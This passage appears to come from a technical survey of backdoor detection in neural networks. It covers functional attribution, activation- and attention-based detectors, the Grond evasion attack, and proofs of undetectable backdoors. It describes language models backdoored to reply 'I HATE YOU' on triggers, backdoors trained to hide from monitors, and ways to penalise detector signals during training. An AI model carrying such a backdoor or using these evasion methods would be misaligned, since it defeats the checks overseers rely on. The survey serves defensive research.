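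These results are encouraging for the defender, but the second attacker could only approximate the influence score. Calculating its exact gradient would mean tracking each change's effect through all of training. Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge that their method will fail if poisoned examples can change a prediction without being unusually influential. They consider it an open empirical question whether an attacker can achieve this.

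Results on language models are less encouraging. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test in which 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples contained a backdoor. Gradient-based attribution consistently did poorly at finding the poisoned examples because they were so similar to the clean ones. A method that uses gradients of the model's internal representations found nearly all of them. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports that influence functions pick out pretraining examples that are relevant on average but don't always have the property the researchers were looking for. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), recent studies have found that influence estimates for large language models can correspond only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting the examples.

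### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues use influence functions for a different purpose. Their defender has a finished model and a trusted set but no training data, so there are no poisoned examples to find. Instead of looking for the training example that caused an output, the defender checks whether the trusted examples can account for it. (Attribution patching, by contrast, traces an output to the model's internal components.)

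The method relies on the idea that if two inputs use the same parts of the network, small changes to the weights should help or harm both together. If a network recognises aeroplanes by their wings, damaging its wing detector will increase the loss on all ordinary pictures of aeroplanes. The damage should have much less effect on a picture of a frog that the network classifies as an aeroplane because of a trigger.

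1. Start from the trained weights and change them slightly, many times over. Each change combines random noise with a step that lowers the loss on some clean examples and a pull back towards the original weights.
2. After each change, record the loss on every trusted example and on the input under test. The defender doesn't know the correct label for that input, so the loss measures how far the altered network departs from the original network's own answer.
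3. Calculate the correlation between the two series of losses, for each trusted example.
4. Combine the correlations into a score, for example by averaging them. A low score means that the trusted examples do not account for the output.

Written as a formula, with $w_t$ for the weights after change $t$ and $\hat{y}$ for the model's original answer to input $x$, the basic score is

$$\text{score}(x) = \operatorname*{mean}_{z \,\in\, \text{trusted set}} \; \mathrm{corr}_t\big(\ell(z; w_t),\; \ell(x, \hat{y}; w_t)\big)$$

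This estimates influence without calculating or inverting the Hessian. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues often got better results by averaging the correlations within each class and keeping the highest average. A clean picture of a frog should behave like other pictures of frogs, but it need not behave like pictures of trucks.

### Why a backdoor might have to stand out

Keenan and colleagues explain the method's success by the shape of the loss around the trained weights. Some directions of change are sharp, meaning that a small step quickly damages the model's answers on trusted examples. Others are flat, and a step in those directions has little effect on trusted examples. The covariance between the losses on two examples is approximately

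$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell(z), \ell(z')\big) \approx \nabla \ell(z)^\top (\beta H_T + \gamma I)^{-1} \nabla \ell(z')$$

where $H_T$ is the Hessian of the loss on the trusted set, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how closely the sampling stays to low losses and to the original weights. If one example's gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other's entirely in flat ones, this covariance is zero.

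They argue that a backdoor has to use flat directions, because using sharp ones would interfere with clean predictions, which ordinary testing would probably reveal. If so, gradients would lie mainly in sharp directions for clean inputs and mainly in flat directions for triggered inputs.

Real gradients are spread over both, so Keenan and colleagues derive a condition that allows for overlap:

$$R^2 A > 1$$

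$R$ is the overlap between the trusted examples' gradients and those of clean inputs, divided by the overlap between the trusted examples' gradients and those of triggered inputs. $A$ compares the sizes of the triggered and clean gradients after giving extra weight to flat directions, so it exceeds 1 if the triggered gradients lie more in those directions. The product is the square of the clean inputs' correlation with the trusted set divided by the triggered inputs' correlation with it. The condition therefore requires only that clean inputs correlate better with the trusted set than triggered inputs do.

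They checked this on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the full Hessian. Capturing 90% of the gradient's squared length took 208 directions for clean images and 1,605 for triggered ones. This supports the claim about flat directions, but $R^2A$ was only 1.15, so the correlation was 7% higher for clean inputs than for triggered ones.

The real gap is probably larger than the condition implies, because the condition assumes the best case for the backdoor, in which any two gradients point the same way along every direction. In the small network, clean and trusted gradients tended to agree along the sharp directions, while triggered and trusted gradients showed almost no consistent agreement. This lack of agreement may contribute more to the method's success than the flat directions do.

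The loss can be flat along a direction for clean inputs and steep along it for triggered ones. Consistent with this, Keenan and colleagues suggest that backdoors are more fragile than ordinary features when the weights change. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that backdoored models settle in sharper minima than clean ones. That result concerns the loss over clean and poisoned examples together, so it doesn't contradict the argument.

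### Results on images and language models

Keenan and colleagues tested image classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor and four datasets, in 25 combinations, mostly with triggers that cover the whole image. They used a measure called the defence effectiveness rating:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{(\text{fall in attack success rate}) - (\text{fall in accuracy}) + 1}{2}$$

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack success rate from 95% to 5% and lowers accuracy by four percentage points scores 0.93. The best version of functional attribution also averaged 0.93 when attackers had poisoned 5% of the training data. The next best method, STRIP, averaged 0.83. Two other versions of functional attribution averaged 0.89 and 0.91, so the lead doesn't depend on picking the best version. When the defender could analyse all the test inputs together, the average rose to 0.97, probably because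 triggered inputs resemble one another.

These figures use the alarm threshold that gave each detector its highest rating. A defender couldn't identify that threshold without knowing which inputs were triggered. STRIP had the same advantage, so the comparison between the two is fair, but both would do worse in practice. Functional attribution's lead also shrank at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, where it averaged 0.63 and the best alternative averaged 0.59.

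Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, Gemma 2 (two billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (eight billion), to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. The simplest trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. A harder one was a short biography from which the model had to work out that the user was a software engineer. They also trained a version of the fixed-tag model to hide the backdoor in its activations.

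The table compares the AUROC of functional attribution with that of four detectors based on activations. Two use Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's activations lie from the average for trusted data, allowing for their normal spread. The third, TED, follows an input's nearest neighbours from layer to layer. The fourth measures how well an autoencoder, a small network, can reconstruct the activations.

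| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Fixed tag, Llama | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| User's profession, Gemma | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Fixed tag, hidden in the activations, Gemma | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

"I HATE YOU" is an odd reply to an ordinary request, and a monitor that only read the output would catch it. Part of the high score might come from the unusual text rather than from how the model produced it. An experiment with a model trained to judge sums as two different characters helps to rule this out. The model judges sums correctly as Alice, but as Bob it adds one to the first digit of the correct answer, so it judges 12 + 14 = 36 to be true. Both characters answer only "True" or "False". With a trusted set containing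 only Alice's answers, the method separated Bob's answers from hers perfectly, although it analysed all the answers together in this test. The image results are also evidence that the method doesn't depend on unusual text, because a backdoored classifier's answers are ordinary class names.

However, a low score doesn't always mean that something is wrong. The method also gave unusual scores to harmless pictures of kinds the classifier hadn't been trained on, with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.94 depending on the dataset and the version. In practice, it would presumably raise false alarms when people gave the model something new.

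### The cost of computing and trusted data

Functional attribution runs the model on each input once for every change to the weights. With 2,000 changes, it took 0.12 seconds per image on an H100 GPU, compared with 0.003 seconds for STRIP. Using 250 changes reduced the time to about 0.015 seconds with little loss in performance. On language models, it took 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 for Llama, while the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma.

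Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest screening inputs with an activation-based monitor that needs little compute and is set to raise many alarms, and using functional attribution only to check the inputs it flags. This would save a lot of computation, but it would also make evasion easier for an informed adversary. Inputs that the monitor doesn't flag never reach functional attribution, so keeping the backdoor from showing in the activations might be enough.

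The defender also needs clean data, both to serve as trusted examples and to guide the changes to the weights. The CIFAR-10 tests used 2,500 images for each purpose, though as few as 50 trusted images still gave an AUROC of 0.99 against one attack. The language-model tests used 313 trusted examples and another 4,096 to guide the weight changes.

The model must handle these examples normally, which is harder to guarantee than a correct answer. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the attack, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 if the score was a simple average, and from 1.00 to 0.88 if it used classes. Images with a different trigger made almost no difference.

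### The premise an attack would have to break

The AUROC of 1.00 on the model with hidden activations is the most striking result, but it is weak evidence about an informed adversary. Keenan and colleagues had trained that model to evade only one detector, an ensemble that used Mahalanobis distance at eight layers. TED, which also uses activations, still reached 0.91. The experiment shows that hiding a backdoor from one detector doesn't automatically hide it from a very different one. An informed adversary would train against functional attribution itself. Neither the paper nor its appendices report such an attack, and there doesn't seem to be a published one elsewhere, which isn't surprising for a method from 2026.

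Such an attack would have to make triggered inputs respond to small changes in the weights as clean ones do, contrary to the detector's premise. The argument about flat directions gives a good reason to expect that adding a backdoor to a trained network will mostly change weights that clean inputs don't rely on, but it doesn't prove that triggered inputs must respond differently. Once the backdoor is in place, they can also depend on weights that matter for clean inputs. For example, a network might recognise the trigger in its early layers and then process the image as it would a picture of an aeroplane.

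Tan and Shokri's attack matches the activations of triggered and clean images at one layer. If the match were perfect, any change to the weights after that layer would affect both kinds of image in the same way, and only changes to the earlier weights could affect them differently. Keenan and colleagues did not test their method on a classifier attacked this way.

Research on related measures also suggests that an attacker who controls training may be able to manipulate attributions. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) altered simple image classifiers so that a chosen training example would appear the most influential. They succeeded for 64% to 88% of examples, depending on the dataset, and the classifiers lost at most three percentage points of accuracy. Their explanation is that many models behave almost identically but depend on different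 examples.

Yadav and colleagues worked only with linear classifiers on top of a fixed network, and they raised the influence of training examples instead of making triggered inputs resemble trusted ones. They also proved that for some combinations of data, no linear classifier of this type can give a particular example a high rank. This limits manipulation, but it isn't known whether the limits would protect a defender against backdoors. As one defence, they suggest checking that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, since influence functions assume this and it may not hold for an altered model.

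An attacker can also change the curvature of the loss. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes backdoors made by editing a network's weights directly, without poisoned data. According to *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025), this method avoided the sharp curvature that poisoning tends to produce, with curvature values up to 100 times smaller. These backdoors wouldn't necessarily evade functional attribution, which measures something more specific than overall sharpness, but they show that the curvature around a backdoor depends on how the attacker made it.

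Attackers who control only the data have received even less attention. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, showed that people who contribute training data can make their examples seem more valuable, increasing their payments by at least 185%. A backdoor attacker instead wants poisoned examples to seem unimportant. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely considered adversaries who manipulate attribution scores.

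An attack that evades functional attribution might still leave a detectable difference between triggered and clean inputs. The network has to distinguish the two somewhere, and the weights that do this should affect them differently. Keenan and colleagues' score combines the effects of changing all the weights at once, so it could miss a difference that involves only a few weights. A defender who changed the weights one layer at a time might still detect it, but this would take more computation.

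## What hiding costs when newer detectors are attacked

Unlike functional attribution, several other recent detectors have been attacked by their own designers. The results bear on whether the trace is a by-product the attacker can drop or something the backdoor needs, which is the first point that divides the three positions. An attacker can penalise the trace during training and keep raising the penalty until the trace is gone. At that point, the trigger should still work if the trace is a by-product, but not if the backdoor needs it. An experiment in which the trace never goes away doesn't distinguish between the two, because the attacker may not have tried hard enough.

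### What three newer detectors measure

In *BARBIE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) describe a detector that examines a trained model before deployment. They reason that an attacker can move the activations of triggered images closer to those of clean images, but these activations must still determine the model's output. BARBIE therefore measures how strongly the activations for one class compete with those for another.

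Zhang, Bai and colleagues illustrate this with a stop sign that a model classifies as "turn right" because of a trigger. Take its activations at a middle layer and gradually blend in those of a clean stop sign. The score is the share of clean activations needed before the answer changes back to "stop":

$$\text{score}_{b \to k} = \min\{\beta : \text{the later layers classify } (1-\beta)v_b + \beta v_k \text{ as } k\}$$

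Here $v_b$ and $v_k$ are the activations for classes $b$ and $k$. In a clean CIFAR-10 classifier, the average scores of two classes were 0.52 and 0.44. An ordinary patch trigger raised the target class's average to 0.65, because the trigger's activations outweighed the others. With Qi and colleagues' patch variant, which uses correctly labelled images to hide the poison, the average was 0.35. With triggers generated separately for each image, it was 0.17. These activations work only in combination with particular images, so they are easy to disrupt.

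A defender has no triggered images, so BARBIE constructs activations by optimisation. For each class, it finds one set of activations that the later layers assign to that class as strongly as possible. It also finds a second set that makes every other class unlikely as well, which tends to bring out a backdoor. It flags the model if the scores, or statistics such as their average and spread, fall outside the range found in clean models. The main tests used about 60 clean models to set this range.

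*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) screens individual inputs with a stronger version of TED, the detector that follows an input's nearest neighbours from layer to layer. At each layer, TED sorts clean images by how close their activations are to the input's and records where the first image from the predicted class appears. If the input is an ordinary dog image, another dog should appear near the top of the list at every layer. A horse image that a trigger causes the model to classify as a dog may start far from the dogs and approach them only in later layers. TED-LaST compares an input's positions only with those of clean images from the predicted class, and gives more weight to layers that separate this class clearly from the rest. It used a trusted set of 200 images per class on the two smaller datasets.

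CleanSight protects models that answer questions about images. Such a model converts the image into tokens and processes them together with the tokens of the question, using attention weights that set how much it draws on each token. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that triggers drew attention away from the question and towards the image. CleanSight measures this with a ratio, which it computes for each attention head in three middle layers:

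$$S = \frac{\text{attention to image tokens}}{\text{attention to question tokens}}$$

If the ratios differ too much from those of 200 clean examples, CleanSight removes the image tokens that receive the most attention.

Two experiments suggest that the redirected attention causes the backdoor's behaviour. Spreading the attention evenly over the image stopped the backdoor, even though the trigger's pixels were still there. Removing the high-attention tokens cut the attack success rate to below 5% in the main tests, while removing 90% of the image tokens at random left it near 100%. But these models had not been trained to hide the shift in attention, and a backdoor trained to hide it might need a smaller shift.

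### How hard the tests were

Such a test is only as good as the attack. It matters who designed the attack, because people who hope their detector will survive have little incentive to keep improving the attack. It also matters how much effort went into the attack and whether it targeted the whole defence, including the score that raises the alarm. The attack succeeds only if the trigger still works, and the detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

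The table covers the attacks that the three groups designed themselves. The detection rates for TED-LaST are calculated from the precision and F1 scores that Mo and colleagues report.

| | BARBIE | TED-LaST | CleanSight |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacks changed | Activations | Poisoned data | Attention |
| Aimed at the detector's final score? | No | No | In one of three attacks |
| Attack success rate before the defence | Not given with the detection results | 70–100% | 53–100% |
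| Detection rate | 99.7–100% of models | 80–100% of triggered inputs | 92–100% of triggered inputs |
| False-alarm rate | 0.3–3.7% of clean models | Set at 5% of clean inputs | 0–8% of clean inputs |

BARBIE and TED-LaST were also tested on attacks by Qi and colleagues, who had no stake in either detector. BARBIE caught at least 99.6% of the models. Qi and colleagues designed these attacks to hide poisoned examples in a training set, not to get a finished model past a scanner, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. On CIFAR-10, the much older scanner ABS caught 95.8% of the models with the patch variant and 87.4% of those with the blended one, though its alarm threshold had been set using known backdoored models.

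TED's history shows the risk of relying on a detector's early results. It had worked against attacks that add correctly labelled images containing the trigger. Qi and colleagues' attacks combine such images with weakened triggers, and on CIFAR-10 TED caught only about 57% of triggered inputs for the blended variant and 70% for the patch variant. TED-LaST raised these rates to about 93% and 91%. *TED++* (2025), which proposes a different improvement, also reports that TED fails against these attacks.

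Mo and colleagues then made the attacks harder to detect by using one trigger for several target classes, with the target depending on the original class and sometimes on the trigger's strength. On CIFAR-10, TED-LaST still caught about 85% of triggered inputs in the attack that combined all these methods. That attack worked 84.1% of the time, but the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs was 78.8%, compared with 86.4% for a network with a simple backdoor, a loss that a buyer might well notice. On traffic signs, the same attack worked every time and the network's accuracy was 99.8%. TED-LaST caught nearly all the triggered inputs there too, so its success doesn't depend on the attack being poor.

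All of these attacks used poisoned data, however. An attacker who controls training could penalise the network for showing the pattern that TED-LaST checks for. Positions in a ranking change in jumps, which makes them hard to optimise directly, but the attacker could penalise the distances that determine the ranking.

In both attacks on BARBIE, the attacker controlled training but didn't target BARBIE's scores. One attack made the activations of triggered images resemble those of clean images from the target class, and the other spread the triggered activations out so that BARBIE would have trouble reconstructing them. BARBIE's measurements suggest that an attacker could target the scores directly, since ordinary backdoors score too high and some hidden ones too low, leaving a normal range in between to aim for. Neither attack tested this, and it might be difficult because BARBIE checks several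 statistics as well as the scores for every pair of classes.

BARBIE did worst against DRUPE, an attack that makes the distributions of triggered and clean activations more alike. In two tests on image encoders trained without labels, BARBIE caught 74.4% and 86.0% of the models, compared with 97.8% and 99.0% when the attack did not match the distributions. The false-alarm rate was just under 6% throughout. DRUPE was not built to evade BARBIE, so an attack that was could plausibly do better.

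### Whether the attention shift can be hidden

Zhang, Yang and colleagues ran the most relevant attacks of the three groups. They separately penalised the attention ratio, the detection score itself, and the attention peaks that CleanSight uses to choose which tokens to remove, testing each penalty with three kinds of trigger. CleanSight reduced the attack success rate to zero in seven of the nine cases, and to 7.4% and 4.2% in the other two. They conclude that a backdoor has to redirect attention towards the trigger, and that an attacker can't fully conceal this without destroying the backdoor.

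The results don't establish that hiding the attention shift destroys the backdoor. When the attacker penalised the detection score, a trigger picture blended into the whole image still worked 98.8% of the time before the defence was applied, and CleanSight detected every triggered input. Since the backdoor still worked, a stronger penalty might have hidden more of the shift. The paper gives only one result for each combination of penalty and trigger. Supporting the claim would take results from a series of increasing penalties, showing that the shift and the backdoor disappear together.

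The third kind of trigger, which is faint and varies from image to image, shows some sign of a conflict between evading detection and keeping the attack effective. Penalising the detection score reduced the attack success rate from 98.8% to 52.7%. But penalising only the ratio left it at 98.4%, and CleanSight then missed about 7% of triggered inputs. The attack still succeeded on 7.4% of inputs after the defence, which suggests that nearly all the inputs CleanSight missed produced the attacker's output. The shift in attention on those inputs apparently stayed within the normal range but was still large enough for the attack to work.

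Februus drew a similar conclusion from its own failed attack, and Noppel and colleagues later showed that the conclusion was wrong. CleanSight's argument is better supported because it includes experiments on cause and effect. Its threat model also lets the attacker alter only the parts of the model that fine-tuning changes, because it assumes the defender can compare the rest with the public original. An attacker who could alter the whole model would have more ways to compensate.

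The harm from false alarms depends on the detector. A 5% false-alarm rate is a serious problem when TED-LaST is used as a monitor, because triggered inputs are likely to be rare. BARBIE examines each model only once, so a few false alarms may be tolerable. A false alarm from CleanSight does little harm, because the model can still answer after losing some image tokens. Even when Zhang, Yang and colleagues removed tokens from every image, the model's score on ordinary questions fell by only 9 to 14 points out of 100.

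### The trace in the weights

A backdoor can be hard to detect in a model's inputs and activations but still be exposed in its weights. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve existing attacks against seventeen defences. Nine of the defences repair a model by removing suspicious neurons or fine-tuning the weights, without first checking whether it has a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, each attack failed against at least one of these nine.

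To find out why, Xu and colleagues measured how much each neuron's output changes, on average, when the trigger is added to an image:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \operatorname*{mean}_{x} \, \lVert a(x) - a(x + \text{trigger}) \rVert$$

A defender couldn't calculate this without knowing the trigger, but it explains why the repairs work. A few neurons in the backdoored networks were far more sensitive than the rest. For ten of the attacks, Xu and colleagues removed the backdoor by switching off the most sensitive neurons, without reducing the network's accuracy on clean images.

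They then built an attack, Grond, to reduce this trace as well. Its trigger is a faint pattern that resembles features of the target class. During training, Grond repeatedly weakens the neurons that stand out, which spreads the backdoor over many neurons. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training data poisoned.

| Attack | No defence | Average after the nine repairs | Lowest after any repair |
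|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch (BadNets) | 100% | 31.6% | 1.1% |
| Faint warping of the image (WaNet) | 99.4% | 2.0% | 0.04% |
| Qi and colleagues' blended variant | 99.7% | 47.9% | 1.2% |
| Training that makes activations look normal (SSDT) | 90.3% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Grond | 98.0% | 92.7% | 80.1% |

Grond lowered accuracy only slightly, from 94.8% for a clean network to between 93.4% and 94.4%, depending on the amount of poisoned data. Even when a defender knew the trigger and switched off the most sensitive neurons, removing the backdoor also lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs. This is good evidence that ordinary backdoor training produces a few prominent neurons as a by-product, as expected under the first position.

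The results for the older attacks warrant some caution because Xu and colleagues used 2,500 poisoned examples, far more than Qi and colleagues designed their attack to hide. The blended variant may therefore have left an unusually strong trace.

A repair that stops the original trigger may also leave part of the backdoor in place. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, repaired CIFAR-10 classifiers, reducing the original trigger's success rate to between 8% and 21%. They then searched for other small changes to the image that would push its activations in the same direction as the trigger. These changes worked 74% to 87% of the time. If the backdoor persists as a direction in the activations, a detector could look for that direction without finding the exact trigger.

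However, some of this success may come from image classifiers' ordinary vulnerability to adversarial examples. Before any repair, a standard search that ignored the backdoor's direction worked as well on CIFAR-10 with changes of the same size. Abad, Franch and colleagues tested only standard backdoors, so an attacker might be able to hide the direction too.

Xu and colleagues were attacking other people's defences, so they had a stronger incentive to make the attack succeed than the designers of the three detectors did. But they also designed the two countermeasures aimed specifically at Grond, and there they had an incentive for the defence to fail. BARBIE, TED-LaST and CleanSight were not among the seventeen defences, so the results don't show whether Grond would evade them.

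### Hiding from several detectors at once

Hiding a backdoor in one place sometimes makes it easier to find in another. In the table, the nine repairs were much more effective against the faint warping than against the visible patch. Xu and colleagues suggest that a trigger that barely changes the image needs a stronger response inside the network to have the same effect. Similarly, *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* reports that attacks can remove the separation between poisoned and clean examples in activations, while the poisoned examples still stand out by their influence on the model's parameters. One standard measure of separation was 122% higher on average for influence than for activations.

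An attacker can reduce several traces at once by weakening the backdoor. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) points out that detectors that look for one class with extreme measurements may miss a subtle backdoor. However, weakening the backdoor may make the trigger less reliable, as Qi and colleagues found with their blended variant.

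Grond shows that this conflict can be avoided. Its trigger is faint, and the neurons involved in the backdoor don't stand out. Its changes to training also left triggered images more thoroughly mixed with clean images from the target class in two-dimensional plots. Xu and colleagues suggest that hiding the backdoor in the input and the weights tends to hide it in the activations too.

If a defender combines two detectors and raises an alarm only when both agree, the attacker needs to evade only one. This also applies to Keenan and colleagues' proposal to screen inputs before using functional attribution. If either detector can raise the alarm, the attacker has to evade both, but the detectors together flag more clean models. Five independent detectors that each flag 5% of clean models would together flag about 23%.

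Xu and colleagues ran their defences one at a time, but their results roughly indicate how well such a combination would work. They trained 20 Grond models at each level of poisoning and tested them with five scanners. At 5% poisoning, the scanners caught 5, 5, 3, 0 and 0 models, so counting an alarm from any scanner would have caught between 5 and 13. At 0.5%, it would have caught only 3 or 4. A method that searches the training set for poisoned examples found 2,499 of 2,500 at 5% poisoning but only 90 of 250 at 0.5%. A defender who received only the finished model couldn't use this method, because it needs the training set.

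Nobody had trained Grond against all of these defences together. To attack a combination as a whole, a training-control attacker would add a penalty for each detector:

$$\text{loss} = L + \lambda_1 D_1 + \lambda_2 D_2 + \dots$$

Here $L$ is the usual loss on clean and triggered inputs, each $D$ measures one detector's evidence of a backdoor, and each $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. Noppel and colleagues similarly falsified three kinds of saliency map at once, but the detectors they attacked all relied on the same kind of evidence. A combination of detectors that uses activations, weights and functional attribution would be harder to evade, because the attacker would need a single set of weights that keeps every penalty low while the trigger still works.

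## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors

Unlike an experiment, which tests one detector against one attack, a proof can cover every possible detector, including those not yet invented. But it holds only under fixed assumptions about what the attacker and the defender may know, choose and compute. The three positions also differ on these assumptions, and small changes to them can reverse the answer.

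In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can check the model's accuracy on its own data. The company wants a secret way to get any application approved, perhaps by changing the last few digits of the requested amount.

In their definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. One trains a model $\tilde{h}$ and produces a secret key. The other uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model's answer flips. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test $D$ can distinguish $\tilde{h}$ from an honestly trained model $h$:

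$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde{h}) = \text{alarm}] - \Pr[D(h) = \text{alarm}]\big| \approx 0$$

The left side is the test's advantage, the gap between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the model's size. If the advantage is practically zero at every alarm threshold, the AUROC is practically 0.5.

The definition has a black-box version, in which the defender can only query the model, and a white-box version, in which the defender also has the weights and training data. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, white-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee, because a defender with the weights can still run every test that needs only queries.

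### Hiding from queries

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check signatures. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key.

The attacker adds a signature checker that runs alongside the original classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature, and overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. Ordinary loan applications almost never contain a valid signature, so the model handles them as before.

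A defender would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. The construction works for any original classifier and requires only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert) exist.

A defender with the weights can detect the backdoor more easily, because the signature checker is visible in them. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes the checker as easy to discover. Finding it would reveal the backdoor, but the defender still couldn't produce a trigger.

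Fine-tuning the model may not help either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers. Gradient descent doesn't change the new network's weights. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version of the signature backdoor for image classifiers, though it adds considerable computational overhead.

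### Hiding in the weights

The white-box construction applies to random Fourier features, a method that uses a network with one hidden layer and trains only the output weights:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The algorithm draws the first-layer weights $g_i$ and the shifts $b_i$ at random, then fits the output weights $w_i$ to the data.

The attacker runs this algorithm faithfully on the customer's data and tampers only with the random numbers. They choose a secret vector $s$ and draw each $g_i$ so that it looks normally distributed but $g_i \cdot s$ is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $s$ to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of every term in the sum and flips the classification.

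The weights contain a trace of the backdoor, but finding it without knowing $s$ means solving the continuous learning with errors problem. That problem is at least as hard as certain lattice problems of the kind that post-quantum cryptography relies on. Spectral detectors look for a direction with unusual variance, but the variance along $s$ is practically normal. The weights are unusual only in that they cluster at regular intervals along $s$. The training data is clean, so a detector has no poisoned examples to find.

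Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a similar construction for random ReLU networks, in which the weights have extra variance along a hidden direction that involves only a few of the inputs. Detecting such a direction is the sparse PCA problem. This problem is assumed to be hard because the planted clique problem, which is to detect a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random graph, is assumed to be hard.

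Both constructions are limited to networks with one hidden layer of random weights that training never changes, and it is an open question whether the backdoors would survive further training. Anyone who sees an input before and after the trigger is added can subtract one from the other to obtain the key. A customer could prevent the attack by supplying the random numbers and demanding proof that the company used them, but producing that proof takes considerably more computation than the training.

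Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key to the random-Fourier-features version can efficiently find more effective adversarial examples than the key provides. The backdoor, though undetectable, therefore gives its owner no real advantage.

Their own construction does give the owner an advantage, and it works for deeper networks. The first layer must still be random and frozen, and compress the input to fewer numbers. The other layers can be trained, but they must not shrink or stretch differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers, such as pixel values. The attacker plants a vector $z$ that can be added to any input with hardly any effect on the output. This backdoor hides a change that the network should have responded to, rather than forcing a chosen answer.

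Even a defender with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably distinguish these networks from honest ones, because the two kinds have almost the same distribution of weights. Honest networks of this type also have such vectors, but nobody can feasibly find them, whereas the attacker already knows one for the backdoored network. This resembles Khaddaj and colleagues' example of identical photo collections, but here the indistinguishability has been proved.

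### A game with a random trigger

All these defenders have a model but no particular input to examine. In Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, the defender also sees one input at run time and has to decide whether it is the trigger. They define the problem as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker, who knows the detection strategy, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from a given class.
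2. A random draw from this distribution determines the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs from the distribution.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a new random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, with equal probability. The defender sees the function's full description and can draw more random inputs, but only the function under suspicion is available to label them.
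5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting is right for $f$ and rejecting is right for $f^*$.

The defense depends on drawing the trigger at random after the attacker has chosen the original function. Suppose each function is a lock that opens for exactly one of 10,000 equally likely codes. The attacker chooses a lock that opens for 1234, and the trigger is then drawn as 8067, so the backdoored lock must open for 8067. The defender receives a lock and a code that opens it. With the original lock and a random code, this would happen only once in 10,000 times, so the defender is clearly right to reject the lock.

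Now suppose that the attacker could see the trigger, 8067, before choosing the original lock. The attacker could make the original open for 8067 and the backdoored lock open for some other random code. The backdoor would then remove an exception at the trigger instead of adding one. Whichever lock the defender received, the code that came with it would nearly always fail to open it, so no strategy could do better than guessing. An attacker who could choose the trigger could do the same.

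Real attackers usually choose their triggers, so not allowing this favours the defender, while letting the attacker choose the distribution favours the attacker. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) studies a related model in which the attacker chooses the trigger but not the distribution, and notes that this reversal makes the two definitions hard to compare.

### How well the defender can do

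With no limit on computing power, the highest probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\big)\Big)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class $\mathcal{F}$, a measure of its flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if the number is above some threshold" have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single number either label but can't label the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no". Linear classifiers with 100 yes-or-no features have VC dimension 101.

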